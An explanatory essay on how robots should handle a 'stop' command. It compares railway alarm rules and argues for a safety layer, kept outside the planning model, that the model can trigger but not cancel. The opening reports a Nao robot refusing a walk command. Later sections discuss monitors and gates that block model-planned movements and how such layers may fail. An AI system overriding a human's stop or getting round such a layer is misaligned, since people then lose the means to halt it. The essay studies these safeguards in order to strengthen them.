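Briggs and Scheutz showed a Nao, a small humanoid robot, refusing a command. When a person told it to walk forward, it declined because its sonar detected no support ahead. It declined a second time because walking was unsafe. Then the person said "I will catch you", and the robot walked.

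The robot accepted a person's promise to catch it without checking whether the person could. The risk was small with a Nao, but a robot with someone's hand in its gripper shouldn't resume just because a bystander says it's fine. In another demonstration, the robot rejected an order because the speaker didn't have the right role. That test suits orders to move but not "stop".

Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that the way a robot declines a command also matters. This is relevant even to a robot that never refuses to stop, because some robots can't stop immediately. A care robot could say "I'm putting you down now" so that the patient doesn't think it is ignoring them.

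### How trains delay the brake

Railways compromise between stopping at every alarm and letting someone judge whether to stop. Under the EU's technical rules for passenger trains (EUR-Lex, 2025), the effect of a passenger alarm depends on where the train is. If the train is standing at a platform or leaving one, the alarm applies the brakes at once, and the driver can't cancel the braking until the train has stopped.

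Anywhere else, the driver has about ten seconds to acknowledge the alarm before the train brakes automatically. A driver who acknowledges it can carry on to a safer place, and can also override the automatic braking at any time. Passengers can't cancel the alarm once they have triggered it.

In the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1303/2014* (2014), as amended in 2019, the alarm for a fire on a train in a tunnel alerts the driver to a problem, and the train leaves the tunnel whenever possible, the opposite of what the crew did in 1972. If appropriate, the train may instead stop at an evacuation and rescue point inside. Japan also changed its rule after the Hokuriku fire. The trade magazine Mass Transit's *Sapporo* reports that all the JR companies urge drivers not to stop in a tunnel or on a bridge, but have no clear instructions for a train that has already stopped in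 a tunnel.

The ten-second delay also prevents needless stops, each of which interrupts traffic for at least ten minutes, according to *Train alarm system*, a page by SNCF, the French national railway company.

Passengers need to know that the alarm has worked. OTIF (2026), an intergovernmental organisation for international rail transport, explains in its guide to the rules that passengers should notice either the braking or a sign that the driver has acknowledged the alarm within ten seconds. If the part that alerts the driver is not working, the alarm applies the brakes immediately.

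A robot carrying a patient could follow the same pattern:

| Situation | Train | Robot carrying a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Safe stopping place at hand | Brakes at once at a platform | Lowers the patient at once beside the bed |
| No safe stopping place yet | Driver has ten seconds to respond | Robot holds still while a nurse has a second or two to choose where to put the patient down |
| Nobody responds | Brakes automatically | Starts the descent its designer planned |
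| Alarm link has failed | Brakes at once | Starts the planned descent at once |
| Person who raised the alarm | Notices braking or an acknowledgement | Hears the robot say what it is doing |

A robot can't use the railway's ten-second delay unchanged, because an arm moving at 250 millimetres per second would travel 2.5 metres in that time. A train can delay stopping because the person who raised the alarm is usually on board, but a robot may be moving towards that person. The robot should end any such movement immediately and use the delay only to choose where and how to come to rest. The railway rule also relies on a trained driver who can find out what has happened. A language model could take the driver's place only with separate evidence that it can make this decision safely.

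### Three designs

The simplest design is a *fixed halt*, in which every detected "stop" triggers the same standstill. In the second, a *judging model* interprets the words and the scene and decides whether to halt. In the third, a *fixed path with a flexible ending*, the robot always stops moving towards people but chooses how to come to rest.

With a flexible ending, a stop would work like this:

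1. A separate detector recognises the command and signals a safety controller.
2. The controller immediately blocks every movement that would bring a part of the robot closer to a person or press harder on them.
3. The robot's planner chooses a way to come to rest from the movements that remain, such as finishing a step or opening the gripper.
4. If the robot isn't at rest within a set time, the controller starts a default response that the designer has tested.

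The table shows what each design would probably do:

| Situation | Fixed halt | Judging model | Fixed path, flexible ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm swings towards a worker | Halts | Halts if the model recognises the danger | Halts |
| Gripper closes on a hand | Arm halts, but the grip stays closed | Opens the gripper or carries on | Arm halts, then the gripper opens |
| Patient is in the air | Leaves the patient hanging | Lowers the patient or continues the lift | Ends the lift and lowers the patient |
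| Humanoid is in mid-stride | May fall | Finishes the step or keeps walking | Finishes the step, then stands or sits |
| Robotaxi has lost track of a person it hit | Stays put | May pull over | Stays put |
| Television says "stop" | Halts needlessly | Probably carries on | Comes to rest needlessly |

For a cart or an arm that holds nothing dangerous, the fixed halt is the best choice. It does little harm when triggered by mistake, and engineers can test it thoroughly because it always works the same way. Letting the robot vary how it stops would add ways to fail without making anyone much safer.

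Robots that balance or carry people need the flexible ending. Its main weakness is that the controller needs information about where people are, which the Cruise car lacked. If the robot loses track of someone nearby, the controller should block all travel, as if every direction led towards a person, and allow only movements the designer has approved for this case, such as a slow descent that a carer can interrupt. On a humanoid, even the fixed part of the design depends on balance software whose failure rate nobody has established.

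Eide and Holt propose a similar sequence for robots that run into trouble. The robot secures any object it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. The sequence should begin by ending any pressure on people. Securing the object first makes sense for a tray of cups, but if the gripper is holding someone's hand, it would make the injury worse.

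The judging model would prevent the needless stop caused by the television, but it could also let the robot keep moving after a patient says "stop". It is better suited to remarks that a keyword spotter would miss, such as "my sleeve is caught".

### A safety layer outside the model

Both designs with a fixed path assume that part of the stop should be independent of the model that plans the robot's actions. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of separation. They propose one layer that monitors the robot for risks and another that intervenes. The second layer has a gate that can reject a plan and a gate that can block or change an unsafe movement just before the motors carry it out.

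Proponents of a separate safety layer mainly argue that if a robot relies only on a model trained to behave safely, nothing else prevents the movement when the model misjudges an unfamiliar scene. Catastrophic failures are also rare in real-world training data, so a model has few chances to learn from them. Engineers can test and update a separate layer without retraining the model. Steinberg and Gal's experiments also support the separation, because the prompts that best protected models against false warnings also made them ignore most real hazards.

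The best argument against an independent layer is that it is too simple to reliably tell harmful actions from helpful ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a filter for physical movements can't recognise when handing someone a knife is dangerous. Such filters also rely on a list of unsafe conditions and a model of how the robot moves, and either may be wrong in a cluttered home. The layer might also interrupt a good rescue, much as a simple rule stopped the train in the Hokuriku Tunnel. As models improve, the independent layer could become the less reliable part of the robot and cause more harm than it prevents.

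This objection is serious for a layer that controls every detail of the stop, but weaker for one that only ends movement towards people. It is also weaker if the model can trigger a stop but not cancel one. Suppose the keyword spotter misses 10% of needed stops and the model misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both systems miss the same stop in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of cases. The true figure would probably be higher, because both may depend on the same microphone. The robot would also stop for false alarms from either system.

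With this arrangement, designers can give a better model more freedom to choose how the robot comes to rest. Letting it cancel a stop would require much stronger evidence. As with a stop detector, ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a mistake, and many of them would have to use scenes that the model is likely to misread, such as a hand hidden behind the robot's own arm.
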